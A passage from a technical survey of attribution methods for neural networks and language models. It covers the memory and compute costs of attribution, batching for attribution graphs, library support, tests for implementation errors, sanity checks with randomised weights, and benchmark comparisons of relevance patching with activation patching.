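out = fused_attention(scale_grad(q, 0.25),
                      scale_grad(k, 0.25),
                      scale_grad(v, 0.5))
```

Methods that use the attention weights themselves, including attention rollout and the QK fix, still need the slower unfused code.

Grouped-query attention causes a different problem. In Llama 3.1 8B, each layer's 32 query heads share 8 sets of keys and values, so four heads use each key. The gradient at a shared key is the sum of the contributions from its four heads, which can cancel. If they are 3, −2, −1 and 0, the key scores 0. This total is the right estimate for an experiment that patches the shared key, since the patch affects all four heads. A researcher who wants to know what each head does with the key has to copy it four times before the attention computation and read the gradient at each copy.

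### How much memory the head outputs take

Consider a model with 32 layers, 32 heads per layer and a residual stream 4,096 numbers wide, running on 1,024 tokens with 2 bytes per number. Each head writes a full-width vector to the stream at every position. Storing all of these takes

32 × 32 × 1,024 × 4,096 × 2 bytes ≈ 8.6 GB

Before the output matrix, each head's result is only 4,096/32 = 128 numbers wide. Storing those vectors instead takes

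32 × 32 × 1,024 × 128 × 2 bytes ≈ 0.27 GB

The smaller vectors give the same attribution scores. Let Δz be the change in a head's 128 numbers between two prompts, W the head's block of the output matrix, and g the gradient at the residual stream. The head's output changes by ΔzW, so its score is

(ΔzW) · g = Δz · (Wg)

On the right, the output matrix has moved from the activation to the gradient. For example, take a head with two numbers and a stream with three:

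Δz = (1, 2), W has rows (1, 0, 2) and (0, 3, 1), g = (2, 1, −1)

Then ΔzW = (1, 6, 4), and its dot product with g is 2 + 6 − 4 = 4. Projecting the gradient back gives Wg = (0, 2), and its dot product with Δz is also 4. Backpropagation already computes Wg on its way to the attention weights and values, so scoring the heads this way requires no extra computation. Kramár and colleagues also define a head's output as its value before the output matrix.

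The difference is much greater for MLP neurons. With 16,384 neurons per layer, storing their activations takes about 1.1 GB, while storing the vector each neuron writes to the stream would take 4.4 TB.

Edge scores are harder to fit in memory because every reader has its own gradient. The example model has 96 attention readers and one MLP per layer, plus the unembedding, for a total of 3,105 readers, and their full-width gradients would take 26 GB. The backward pass reaches the last layer first, so a program can score all the edges into one layer and discard its gradients before moving to the layer below. One layer's gradients take about 0.8 GB. The program can also rebuild each earlier head's full-width output, which takes 8.4 MB, from the head's 128 numbers when needed.

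Methods that need the attention weights have to store another 2.1 GB for this model. This amount grows with the square of the prompt length, so a prompt of 8,192 tokens would take 137 GB.

Turning off gradients for the model's weights also saves memory. Attribution doesn't use these gradients, and for a model with 8 billion parameters they would take 16 GB at 2 bytes each. The user then has to request gradients at the token embeddings, because otherwise PyTorch has no tensor to compute gradients for.

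### Packing many targets into one backward pass

One backward pass scores every hidden state, but it doesn't show how relevance passed from individual hidden states in one layer to those in the layer below. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, needed this information to study why language models had chosen a wrong token over a better one. They used AttnLRP to build graphs whose nodes are hidden states, one per token at each layer.

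Suppose two tokens have the values 4 and 2 in the source layer. In the next layer, the first token keeps its value of 4, and the second becomes ¼ × 4 + ¾ × 2 = 2.5. An earlier backward pass gave gradients of 1 and 2 at these two outputs. Ordinary backpropagation combines them into a gradient of 1.5 at each source token, and multiplying by the tokens' values gives scores of 6 and 3. These scores don't show how much of the 6 came through each output.

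Separating them requires one backward pass per output. The first pass starts with the gradients (1, 0), and the second with (0, 2).

| Target | Gradient at the first source token | Gradient at the second | Edge scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| First output | 1 | 0 | 4 and 0 |
| Second output | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2 and 3 |

A prompt with n tokens needs n of these passes for each pair of layers. Tan and colleagues reduce the number by using the batch dimension, which normally lets a GPU process several prompts at once. They make B copies of the source layer's hidden states, run them all forward to the target layer, and give each copy a starting gradient at a different token. The copies don't interact, so one backward pass returns B separate sets of edge scores, and ⌈n/B⌉ passes cover the whole prompt. Tan and colleagues took the idea from circuit-tracer, an open-source library that does the same for features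 in attribution graphs.

The next table gives their times in seconds on one A100 GPU, using the language model Qwen3-0.6B.

| Prompt length | B = 1 | B = 4 | B = 8 | B = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 63 tokens | 0.26 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| 252 tokens | 1.26 | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.09 |
| 754 tokens | 2.63 | 1.02 | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| 1,508 tokens | 6.23 | 3.08 | 2.67 | 3.45 |

Packing saves time by using parts of the GPU that would otherwise be idle, not by reducing arithmetic, since each pass does B times as much work. This is why 16 copies make the calculation about 13 times as fast at 63 tokens, while the best speedup at 1,508 tokens is 2.3 times, with 8 copies. Memory keeps growing with B, from 89 MB to 1,290 MB at the longest length. These figures are smaller than the model's weights, so they evidently count only the additional memory.

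Tan and colleagues describe time and memory as roughly proportional to model size, but in their results time grows more slowly than that. With 8 copies and 1,508 tokens, Qwen3-8B took 13.3 seconds, about 5.5 times as long as Qwen3-0.6B, although it has about 13 times as many parameters.

Prompt length remains the main obstacle. Tan and colleagues' longest prompts, from a benchmark for AI agents, averaged 12,374 tokens, which gives 153 million possible edges for each pair of layers. They therefore skip targets with little relevance and prune the edges. One pruning option keeps edges in descending order of absolute relevance until they account for a chosen share of the total. With edge scores of 5, −3, 1 and 1 and a share of 80%, it keeps the first two. They also sum over the entries of each hidden state instead of tracking them separately, so their graphs show which positions matter but not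 which heads or neurons.

### Passes per method

The number of passes gives a rough comparison of cost. In this table, L is the number of layers.

| Method | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|
| Saliency, gradient×input, guided backpropagation | 1 | 1 |
| Epsilon rule, AttnLRP, LTP | 1 | 1 |
| DeepLIFT | 2 | 1 |
| Integrated gradients with m points | m | m |
| ALTI-Logit | 2 | 0 |
| UNPACK | 1 | 0 |
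| Attribution patching, for components or edges | 2 | 1 |
| GIM, for edges | 2, plus one more softmax per head | 1 |
| Attribution patching with the QK fix | 2, plus less than the cost of 2 more | 1 |
| AtP*, including GradDrop | The same as with the QK fix | 1 + L, or 1 + (L + 1)/2 with reuse |
| Activation patching of N components | N + 2 | 0 |
| Attribution graph with T targets | 1 | T, or ⌈T/B⌉ larger ones |

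GIM needs only one forward pass to score tokens, because Edin and colleagues compare each token's embedding with that of a blank space, and the program can look up both without running the network.

Activation patching of every head at every position in the example model would take 1,048,578 forward passes, while attribution patching takes three passes. The difference in compute between the faster methods matters less if the researcher then checks the highest-ranked components. Checking 1,000 of them takes 1,000 forward passes, so even GradDrop's 32 extra backward passes add only about 3%.

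Passes also differ in how much memory they use. Captum's *Algorithm Comparison Matrix*, a documentation page for Meta's attribution library, lists the memory use of integrated gradients as proportional to the number of points on the path. This applies when the software runs all the points as one batch. Running them in smaller batches takes less memory but usually more time. The table also lists DeepLIFT at one pass per example, but this count leaves out the run on the baseline.

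The counts also omit programming effort. ALTI-Logit's second forward pass is written by hand to match the model's architecture. Arras and colleagues had to adapt it to RMSNorm and grouped-query attention for Llama, and they left out BERT because it places normalisation differently, which would have required a substantial redesign. Their stop-gradient code for relevance propagation worked on all three model families they tested.

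### What the libraries support

Captum is the broadest of the libraries. It covers saliency, gradient×input, integrated gradients, DeepLIFT, guided backpropagation, the deconvnet and several methods that remove inputs, and it can apply many of them to internal layers or single neurons. Its support for methods that alter derivatives is more limited. Its version of DeepLIFT has the rescale rule but not RevealCancel, and it replaces the gradient only at a small set of nonlinear functions, so users have to add any others themselves. Its guided backpropagation changes only ReLUs, so on a transformer with GELU or SiLU it returns the ordinary gradient.

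LXT provides AttnLRP for relevance propagation in transformers, while LRPx provides both AttnLRP and the version with constant attention weights. Support depends on the model. Edin and colleagues left AttnLRP out of their tests on Google's Gemma models because nobody had implemented it for Gemma. Their own method is available as the Python package GIM.

Circuit-tracer builds attribution graphs, but it needs transcoders trained for the model being studied. The TransformerLens library rewrites language models so that users can read and change the values inside each attention head, which makes it suitable for activation patching and attribution patching. Tan and colleagues note that the library limits Qwen3 models to 2,048 tokens by default, far too few for their longest prompts.

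### Tests that catch errors

A mistake in the backward pass rarely stops the program, so the user has to test the code deliberately.

The easiest test is to run the original and altered models on the same prompts and compare their logits, which should match except for rounding. A mismatch usually means the rewritten forward code has a mistake, such as the wrong ε in a normalisation layer or a missing attention mask. This test can't find errors in the derivatives.

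The zero-bias check from Arras and colleagues tests the derivatives. Removing the biases changes the network's output, so the token scores should add up to the new logit, not the original one. If they don't, testing one operation at a time shows where the error is:

```python
x = torch.randn(4, 64, dtype=torch.float64, requires_grad=True)
y = rms_norm(x, gain, eps)
g = torch.randn_like(y)
(grad,) = torch.autograd.grad(y, x, g)
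assert torch.allclose((x * grad).sum(), (y * g).sum())
```

The random g stands in for the gradient from later layers. If the programmer forgets the stop-gradient, the left side is almost zero and the test fails. For AttnLRP, which loses relevance at the softmax, this test works on the two attention products separately but not on the whole head.

A wrong rule can still conserve the total attribution. For example, a stop-gradient on one factor of a product does this. Tests on small cases with known answers can distinguish such rules from correct ones. For the gated MLP unit with g = 1 and u = 2, the code should assign 0.731 to each input, while a stop-gradient on the gate branch would assign 0 to g and 1.462 to u.

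Finite differences provide an independent check. With every rule switched off, the gradient should match

(f(x + h) − f(x − h)) / 2h

for a small h. If it doesn't, a stop-gradient may still be active somewhere. PyTorch's `gradcheck` function automates this comparison. It needs 64-bit numbers, because small changes disappear in shorter formats. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, the next number after 1 is about 1.008, so adding 0.001 to 1 has no effect.

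With the rules switched on, the gradient should match the derivative of a version of the function in which the detached values stay fixed, rather than that of the original function. The programmer can check this by saving those values from one run and reusing them when changing x. For RMSNorm on the vector (3, 4), increasing the 3 slightly while keeping the saved scale of 3.536 gives a slope of 0.283 for the first output, the value the stop-gradient code should return. Recomputing the scale gives the original function's derivative, 0.181.

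Code that separates heads and edges needs its own checks. The heads' outputs should add up to the attention layer's output, apart from any bias, and the gradients at all the copies of the stream should add up to the gradient at the original. The scores of each component's outgoing edges should add up to its attribution patching score. If the code omits a reader, that sum will lack the reader's share.

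## Does the altered graph still describe the model?

An altered rule can produce misleading scores even when it is implemented correctly. Some rules give different scores to two networks that compute the same function, and some produce scores that barely change when the network's weights change. Others give correct totals but wrong individual scores. Integrated gradients leaves the graph unaltered, but an impossibility theorem also limits what it can show.

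### One function, two sets of scores

Sundararajan and colleagues call two networks functionally equivalent if their outputs match on every input. Implementation invariance requires an attribution method to give such networks identical scores. Training can produce different weights for the same function, for instance from different random starts, and they argue that the explanation shouldn't depend on which weights result. Otherwise, as *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* points out, the scores may carry information about the architecture instead of the function.

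A function's gradient doesn't depend on how software computes the function, but attributions from rules that replace derivatives one operation at a time may. For example, the product x₁x₂x₃ equals 24 at (2, 3, 4). If the software multiplies x₁ by x₂ first, the half rule assigns 12 to x₃ and 12 to the product x₁x₂, which is then split into 6 for x₁ and 6 for x₂. If the software multiplies x₂ by x₃ first, x₁ gets 12 instead of 6.

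| Method | Scores for (x₁x₂)x₃ | Scores for x₁(x₂x₃) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half rule | 6, 6, 12 | 12, 6, 6 | 24 |
| Integrated gradients from zero | 8, 8, 8 | 8, 8, 8 | 24 |
| Gradient×input | 24, 24, 24 | 24, 24, 24 | 72 |

For integrated gradients, the derivative with respect to x₁ at a fraction α of the path is α²x₂x₃. The average of α² over the path is ⅓, so each input gets a third of 24. The gradient×input attributions add up to the wrong total, but each one correctly gives the amount the output falls, 24, when that input alone is set to zero.

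The grouping can matter in real models. Some attention layers leave out the softmax so that the software can multiply keys by values before multiplying by the query, which takes less computation on long prompts. The output is the same in either order, but the half rule gives the query a quarter of the relevance if the software multiplies it by the key first, and half if the query comes last.

DeepLIFT also breaks invariance. Sundararajan and colleagues compare two networks:

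f = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))

g = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

The expressions inside the outer ReLUs differ only when x₁ is less than 1, where both networks output 0. At x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 1, both output 1. With a baseline of zeros, the input to the outer ReLU rises from −1 to 1 in f, giving a multiplier of ½, but from 0 to 1 in g, giving a multiplier of 1.

| Method | Scores in f | Scores in g |
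|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 1.5, −0.5 | 1.5, −0.5 |
| DeepLIFT, rescale rule | 1.5, −0.5 | 2, −1 |
| Epsilon rule, ε = 0 | 3, −1 | 3, −1 |

Sundararajan and colleagues report that relevance propagation also scores these two networks differently. The epsilon rule described earlier scores them the same, because in a ReLU network it is equivalent to gradient×input, which gives the same scores for any two networks that compute the same function. In both networks, the remaining −1 is assigned to the bias.

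The objection is weaker for internal components. Which attention head copied a name is a question about one particular network, and another network with the same outputs may have no such head. Activation patching also depends on the graph, since an experimenter can patch the product x₁x₂ only in a program that computes it.

This reply justifies scores that depend on which components exist, but not scores for the same component that depend on how the software groups later multiplications. The true gradient at a component depends only on the function that the rest of the network computes from it, so rewriting later layers without changing that function leaves the gradient unchanged. The objection holds in full for inputs. Changing x₁ has the same effect under either grouping, so no experiment on the inputs could explain why its score should be 6 in one program and 12 in another. Programmers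 can avoid the problem here by treating the whole product as one operation and giving each factor a third of the credit.

### Maps that survive random weights

An attribution map that describes what a network has learned should change when the network loses that learning. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in two ways in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. First, they replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, either in a single layer or cumulatively from the output layer to the input, and compared the maps before and after. Second, they trained a network on randomly shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of them, then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels.

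Adebayo and colleagues used the image classifier Inception v3 and smaller networks for handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. The ordinary gradient passed both tests, as did GradCAM, which weights the feature maps of the last convolutional layer by their average gradients. Guided backpropagation failed, and its maps seemed not to change as the weights were randomized. They compare such methods to an edge detector, which can outline the object in a photograph without using a model.

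Part of that result came from a bug in the original code, which had kept the guided backpropagation maps identical when early layers were randomised. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) confirmed the bug in *When Explanations Lie*, but their corrected maps still didn't change when they randomised the last layer, which determines the predicted class.

A bird remained visible in the maps from integrated gradients and gradient×input after several blocks of Inception v3 had become random, and the rank correlation of the absolute scores with the originals stayed high. But the correlation of the signed scores fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers changed. The bird remained visible because both methods multiply by the input. On a digit with a black background, for example, every background pixel is 0 and so scores 0, whatever the gradient is. A map can therefore look right even if its signs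 are random, so Adebayo and colleagues warn against judging maps by eye.

### How guided backpropagation recovers the image

Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, proved that guided backpropagation approximately reproduces the input image in a random network with one convolutional layer and many filters. This happens because the ReLU of a filter with random weights w is on for a small image patch y only if w · y is positive. Among the filters that are on, the components at right angles to y average out, and what remains points in the direction of y.

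Guided backpropagation also discards negative signals from higher layers, so it sums these filters with positive coefficients, which reproduces the patch. Ordinary backpropagation sums the same filters with random positive and negative coefficients, which produces noise. The deconvnet ignores the sign of w · y and also produces noise, unless the network has max pooling. With max pooling, the recorded pooling positions mostly select filters that responded to the patch, and the image reappears.

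Nie and colleagues estimate that a colour image needs at most about 1,000 filters of size 3 × 3 for an error below 0.1. The effect requires small filters. In a random network where every hidden unit took the whole image as input, even 70,000 units gave a worse picture than 64 convolutional filters.

The theorem covers random weights, and training changes the result somewhat. In a trained VGG-16, a standard image classifier, the early filters respond mainly to edges, so the map loses patches without edges but keeps the rest of the image. The map still depended little on the class. Nie and colleagues chose two random classes for each of 10,000 images and found that saliency maps differed much more between the two classes than guided backpropagation or deconvnet maps did. They also altered a picture of a panda slightly so that the network classified it as a "busby", a tall fur hat. The saliency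 map changed significantly, but the other two maps stayed almost the same.

The guided maps depended on the convolutional layers. Randomising the first layer blurred the maps, and training more of the convolutional layers removed more of the background. Training the final dense layers made almost no difference. Guided backpropagation therefore shows some of what the early filters detect, but very little about how the network chooses a class.

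### How relevance loses the class

Sixt and colleagues found a similar failure in relevance propagation, with a different cause. The alpha-beta rule with α = 1 and β = 0 passes back only positive shares, so each layer multiplies the relevance by a matrix with no negative entries. They proved that, under mild conditions, a long product of such matrices approaches a rank-one matrix, which turns every starting vector into a multiple of the same vector. Choosing a different class can then change the scale of the map but not its pattern.

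A small example shows how quickly this happens. Suppose each layer has two units, left and right. At each step down, the left unit sends 70% of its relevance to the left unit below and 30% to the right, while the right unit sends 40% to the left and 60% to the right. The explanation of "cat" starts with all the relevance on the left, and the explanation of "dog" with all the relevance on the right.

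| Layers passed | "Cat": left, right | "Dog": left, right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| 1 | 0.70, 0.30 | 0.40, 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.61, 0.39 | 0.52, 0.48 |
| 5 | 0.572, 0.428 | 0.570, 0.430 |

Each layer shrinks the difference between the two explanations to 0.3 times its previous size. Negative shares can prevent this shrinking. If the left unit sent 150% to the left and −50% to the right, and the right unit sent −40% to the left and 140% to the right, the difference would grow by a factor of 1.9 at each layer, and the totals would still be conserved.

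To measure convergence in real networks, Sixt and colleagues replaced the relevance at a chosen layer with two random vectors, passed both back, and compared their directions, using 200 images for each network. On VGG-16 and ResNet-50, a deeper classifier with residual connections, most of the altered rules brought the two vectors to a cosine similarity of at least 0.99, where 1 means identical directions. These rules included guided backpropagation, the deconvnet and common versions of the alpha-beta rule. They produced almost identical maps for the correct class and a random class.

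DeepLIFT was the only altered rule that did not converge. The tested version tracks positive and negative relevance separately but lets each affect the other at every weighted sum. When Sixt and colleagues removed this mixing, DeepLIFT converged too, which supports their explanation. The epsilon rule also did not converge, but they count it as a gradient method because it uses the true derivatives in a ReLU network.

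Combining rules helped only partly. Sixt and colleagues tested the epsilon rule in the dense layers together with the alpha-beta rule in the convolutional layers, the same combination as in the tissue classifier described earlier. On VGG-16, randomizing the weights changed the maps, but mainly by making some regions brighter or darker, while the detail within each region stayed the same. On ResNet-50, the combination didn't prevent convergence across the whole image.

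This problem can go unnoticed because most pictures in standard datasets contain one main object, so a map that doesn't depend on the class still highlights something sensible. It may also do little harm in some uses, such as Sixt and colleagues' example of brain scans for Alzheimer's disease, where local features are enough to predict the disease and there is no competing evidence. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) proposes that the maps represent the input information the network used, not a score for each input. On that view, the maps may still be informative, but they aren't attributions in the sense used here.

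### What the randomisation tests leave open

A faithful method can fail a randomisation test. Randomising from the top down leaves the lower layers and their activations unchanged. Suppose two hidden units have activations of 10 and 1, and the output is a weighted sum of them. If both weights are replaced with random draws from the same normal distribution, the first unit still makes the larger contribution, ignoring signs, about 94% of the time. A perfectly faithful method would therefore give similar rankings before and after randomisation, although the signs would agree only by chance. Adebayo and colleagues found the same pattern for integrated gradients.

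Passing the tests also doesn't show that a method is faithful. A program that returned new random noise for every network would pass perfectly, because its maps before and after the change would be unrelated. The tests can show that a method ignores something it needs to use, but they can't rank the methods that pass.

The results also depend on the images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images with several objects, only one of which determined the correct label. Both ordinary and guided backpropagation highlighted the relevant object, and both gave visibly different maps for an untrained network. The paper concludes that these tests give no reason to prefer either method.

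This result is consistent with the earlier ones. Nie and colleagues found that guided backpropagation responds to a network's convolutional filters, which differ between networks trained on different tasks. Guided backpropagation failed to distinguish two classes within the same network, which is a harder test than distinguishing two trained networks.

There is also evidence that gradient methods and DeepLIFT respond to the weights. In *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021), DeepLIFT and every method that left the gradients unmodified gave different attributions when the weights were randomized. For integrated gradients on Inception, the rank correlation between the original and new attributions fell close to zero once the last layer was randomized.

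### Do the same failures occur in transformers?

The experiments by Adebayo, Nie, Sixt and their colleagues used image networks without attention, so their results may not apply to the transformer rules. The stop-gradient rules for normalisation, activations and products keep the signs of the model's weights, so their layer matrices contain negative entries and the rank-one theorem doesn't apply to them. The rules also fix every multiplier during the forward pass, whereas guided backpropagation discards signals according to their sign in the backward pass. These differences make both failures less likely, but only an experiment could rule them out.

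Attention rollout is more exposed to this problem because it multiplies matrices with no negative entries. In the earlier two-token example, the explained token keeps a share of 0.625 after one layer. Suppose it is the second token in a language model, so that the first can attend only to itself. After 12 layers, the second token's share is 0.625¹², or about 0.4%, and the first token has the rest. With different attention weights, the second token's share would shrink faster or slower, but it would still shrink as long as that token kept attending to the first. The result may reflect the model's depth more than the second token's contribution.

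*Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) ran the cumulative randomisation test on HiT, a vision transformer that produces saliency maps by design. The maps changed a great deal as the weights became random. This is good evidence for HiT's own maps, but the test didn't involve an altered backward pass, so it doesn't support methods such as AttnLRP or GIM.

### Correct totals and wrong predictions

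Conservation requires only that the attributions sum to the logit being explained. For a prompt of 1,000 tokens, a method could satisfy it by giving each token a thousandth of the logit, without using any information about how the model computed that logit.

Even a sensible method can conserve the total and mispredict every single ablation. Compare two functions, the second of which is the saturating function of two inputs from earlier:

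AND(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

OR(x₁, x₂) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂)

When the inputs are 0 or 1, AND outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1, while OR outputs 1 if either is. The table gives the scores for each input when both are 1, with a baseline of zeros.

| | AND | OR |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | ½, ½ | ½, ½ |
| DeepLIFT, rescale rule | ½, ½ | ½, ½ |
| Gradient×input | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Fall in output if one input becomes 0 | 1 | 0 |
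| Fall in output if both become 0 | 1 | 1 |

Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT give scores that sum to the correct total for both functions, but the scores are the same whether both inputs are necessary or either can replace the other. Any method that conserves the total and treats the two inputs equally has this problem. Gradient×input gets both totals wrong, but it exactly predicts the effect of removing either input alone.

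The same ambiguity affects tests on real images. Ancona and colleagues covered parts of a picture with grey squares of different sizes to map which regions seemed important, and only the larger squares produced a map that focused on the main subject. Small squares may have had little effect because the network could still recognise the subject from what remained, much as OR still outputs 1 when one input is missing.

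### A limit on complete and linear methods

Differentiating the unaltered network doesn't guarantee useful scores. According to Arora and colleagues' summary of an impossibility theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues (2024), any attribution method that is both complete and linear can fail to do better than random guessing at inferring how a model would respond to changes near the input. Integrated gradients are both complete, meaning that the total of the scores is fixed, and linear, meaning that the scores for a weighted sum of two models are the weighted sum of their scores.

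Sarpong and Commey describe the result more broadly, as proof that no attribution method can meet a small set of reasonable requirements at once. The narrower statement is more useful for comparing methods because it names the properties that cause the conflict.

A function of one input shows how completeness can hide local behaviour. Compare

F(x) = x and G(x) = 4x − 3x²

with an input of 1 and a baseline of 0. Both functions rise from 0 to 1, so every complete method must give x a score of 1 in both. But if x increases to 1.1, F rises to 1.1 and G falls to 0.77. The score therefore can't tell a researcher whether a small increase in x would raise or lower the output. The ordinary gradient can, since it is 1 for F and −2 for G.

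The same problem arises with many inputs when the output is a sum of separate functions, one for each input. Integrated gradients are linear, so they score the sum by adding the scores for each function. They also give a score of 0 to any input that a function ignores. Each input's score is therefore the change in its own function between the baseline and the input's actual value, whatever the function does near that value.

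Many methods that alter the graph also meet the same two conditions, linearity and completeness. Because their scores can depend on the implementation, linearity in the next table means that the scores add up when two networks are joined by a final weighted sum. Completeness is measured against each method's own baseline, which is zero for the relevance rules.

| Method | Complete | Linear |
|---|---|---|
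| Integrated gradients | Yes | Yes |
| DeepLIFT, rescale rule | Yes, if all nonlinear functions have one input | Yes |
| Epsilon rule | Only without biases or a stabiliser | Yes |
| Transformer rules with constant attention weights | Only without biases | Yes |
| AttnLRP and GIM | No | Yes |
| Gradient×input | No | Yes |
| Gamma and alpha-beta rules | Only without biases | No |
| Guided backpropagation and the deconvnet | No | No |

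AttnLRP does not satisfy completeness because it loses relevance at the softmax. The gamma and alpha-beta rules do not satisfy linearity because they handle positive and negative terms differently. For example, if a final sum adds 3 from one network to −1 from another, the alpha-beta rule with α = 1 and β = 0 assigns a total of 2 to the first network's inputs and 0 to the second's.

This theorem therefore gives DeepLIFT and the bias-free relevance rules no advantage over integrated gradients. Methods outside its conditions aren't necessarily better. Guided backpropagation is neither complete nor linear, and it fails for other reasons. The theorem also doesn't imply that complete and linear methods always fail, or fail at every task. For example, the score of 1 for F and G correctly predicts what happens if x returns to 0.

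Arora and colleagues report that Bilodeau and colleagues recommend choosing a specific task and optimising for it directly. Matryoshka Attribution does this by learning a score for each component. At every training step, it picks a random number of components to keep, partly replaces the others with their values from another prompt, and adjusts the scores to preserve the model's behaviour. Arora and colleagues prove that, after one step of plain gradient descent, the scores are on average a version of integrated gradients plus a constant. Any improvement over integrated gradients must therefore come from further training on the interventions.

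## Measured accuracy against interventions and known answers

Researchers have to measure how accurate a given method is on a particular task, because the impossibility theorem doesn't show this. They use several kinds of test, which can rank the same methods differently because they measure different things.

### What each test rewards

The most direct test compares attribution scores with the effects measured by activation patching. The researcher patches every component of a given kind and calculates the Pearson correlation between the measured effects and the scores. Doubling every score leaves this correlation unchanged, so it doesn't test whether the scores have the right size. It also depends mostly on the components with the largest effects. Suppose four components have true effects of 10, 1, 0 and 0. Scores of 10, 0, 1 and 0 assign the small effect to the wrong component, but the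 correlation is still 0.99. Scores of 0, 1, 0 and 0 are wrong only for the component with the largest effect, but the correlation falls to −0.24.

Token-removal tests replace words in the prompt and measure the output. Comprehensiveness, the measure used in GIM's ablation study, removes the highest-scored tokens first, so higher values are better. Sufficiency, as Edin and colleagues define it, uses the same formula but removes the lowest-scored tokens first, so lower values are better:

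(1/N) × Σᵢ (f(x) − f(x with i tokens removed)) / f(x)

Suppose three tokens add 6, 3 and 1 to an output of 10. Removing them in that order takes away 60%, 90% and then 100% of the output, and the average of these, 0.83, is the comprehensiveness score. Removing them in reverse order takes away 10%, 40% and then 100%, which gives a sufficiency score of 0.5. No ranking can do better on this prompt. If each token instead added a third of the output, every ranking would score 0.67 on both. Comparing a method's scores on two models therefore can't show which model it was more accurate on.

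Other tests use prompts where people know which words should matter. In "The keys to the cabinet are", the subject "keys" determines the form of the verb. These tests are easy to run and interpret, but they measure whether attributions agree with grammar, so a method would fail if it correctly showed that a model relied on the wrong word.

Circuit tests measure whether a small part of the network, called a circuit, can do a task without the rest. In the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which Mueller and colleagues published in 2025, the software keeps a fraction k of the edges, chosen by score, and replaces the others' activations with those from a reference prompt. The faithfulness of the circuit is

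f(k) = (m(circuit) − m(empty)) / (m(full model) − m(empty))

where m is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of the wrong one, and the empty circuit has every edge replaced. A value of 0 means that the circuit recovers none of the model's performance, and 1 means that it recovers all of it. The benchmark combines the results for ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the edges, into two scores:

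CPR = ∫₀¹ f(k) dk

CMD = ∫₀¹ |1 − f(k)| dk

Higher is better for the integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR), and lower is better for the integrated circuit–model distance (CMD). The two metrics can rank methods differently because f can exceed 1, which happens when a circuit leaves out edges that work against the right answer. Suppose one method's circuits have f = 1 at every size, while a second method's circuits have f = 2 when they contain up to half of the edges, with f then falling steadily to 1 for the full model. The second method has a better CPR than the first (1.75 versus 1) but a worse CMD (0.75 versus a perfect 0).

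CPR ranks edges by signed score, so edges that hurt the answer enter the circuit last, while CMD ranks them by absolute value, so strongly negative edges enter early.

### Relevance patching

Relevance patching replaces the gradient in attribution patching with a coefficient from relevance propagation:

Î(n) = (n(x_ref) − n(x_clean)) · ρ(n)

Here ρ(n) is the coefficient that is multiplied by component n's activation to give the component's relevance. The method requires the same amount of computation as attribution patching.

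Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested relevance patching on 100 pairs of prompts like the Mary and John sentences, where the reference prompt swaps the two names. Their general list of rules includes one that holds the attention weights constant, but they didn't use it in these experiments. On the GPT-2 and Pythia models, which have no gated MLPs, the backward pass therefore differs from the ordinary one only at the normalisation layers and the GELU functions. The table gives the correlation with activation patching, first for attribution patching and then for relevance patching.

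| Model | MLP outputs | Attention outputs | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.195, 0.992 | 0.979, 0.962 | 0.753, 0.968 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.551, 0.993 | 0.961, 0.982 | 0.671, 0.884 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.006, 0.956 | 0.461, 0.965 | 0.740, 0.853 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.507, 0.967 | 0.981, 0.986 | 0.728, 0.898 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.501, 0.948 | 0.879, 0.903 | 0.695, 0.874 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 0.717, 0.981 | 0.933, 0.965 | 0.684, 0.922 |
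| Qwen2-7B | 0.471, 0.622 | 0.395, 0.569 | 0.230, 0.549 |
| Gemma-2 2B | 0.910, 0.952 | 0.942, 0.956 | 0.391, 0.769 |

The best-known result is for MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, where two local rules were enough to raise the correlation from 0.006 to 0.956. Attribution patching wasn't necessarily wrong about every MLP before this correction, because one bad estimate for an important layer can destroy the correlation, as in the example with four components. In GPT-2 Small, attribution patching's estimates are especially poor at the first MLP, which acts as an extension of the token embedding.

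Relevance patching helped much less for attention outputs. Attribution patching already had a correlation of at least 0.87 in six of the eight models. Relevance patching raised it by at most 0.032 in five of these and lowered it slightly in the sixth, GPT-2 Small. The exceptions were GPT-2 Large and Qwen2-7B, where attribution patching had done badly.

Relevance patching reached only 0.55 to 0.62 on Qwen2-7B, the largest model in the test. It reached at least 0.92 on Qwen2-0.5B, which belongs to the same family and uses the same rules, so the architecture alone can't explain the low figures. The test included only one model of Qwen2-7B's size, so it can't show whether accuracy generally falls as models grow.

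The same paper compares how well relevance patching and integrated gradients find circuits for subject–verb agreement in Pythia-70M. The circuits were made up of either individual neurons or features from sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to rebuild an activation from a few active features. The researchers used 300 sentences to find the circuits and 100 others to measure their faithfulness, replacing everything outside the circuit with its average activation. Relevance patching was about as faithful as integrated gradients with 10 steps, and somewhat more faithful for neuron circuits. It needed one backward pass instead of ten.

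The evaluation left out the first third of the network because early components often respond to particular words that may not recur in the test sentences. It therefore provides little evidence about accuracy in these early layers, where the backward pass has gone through the most altered operations.

### Finding the subject of a verb

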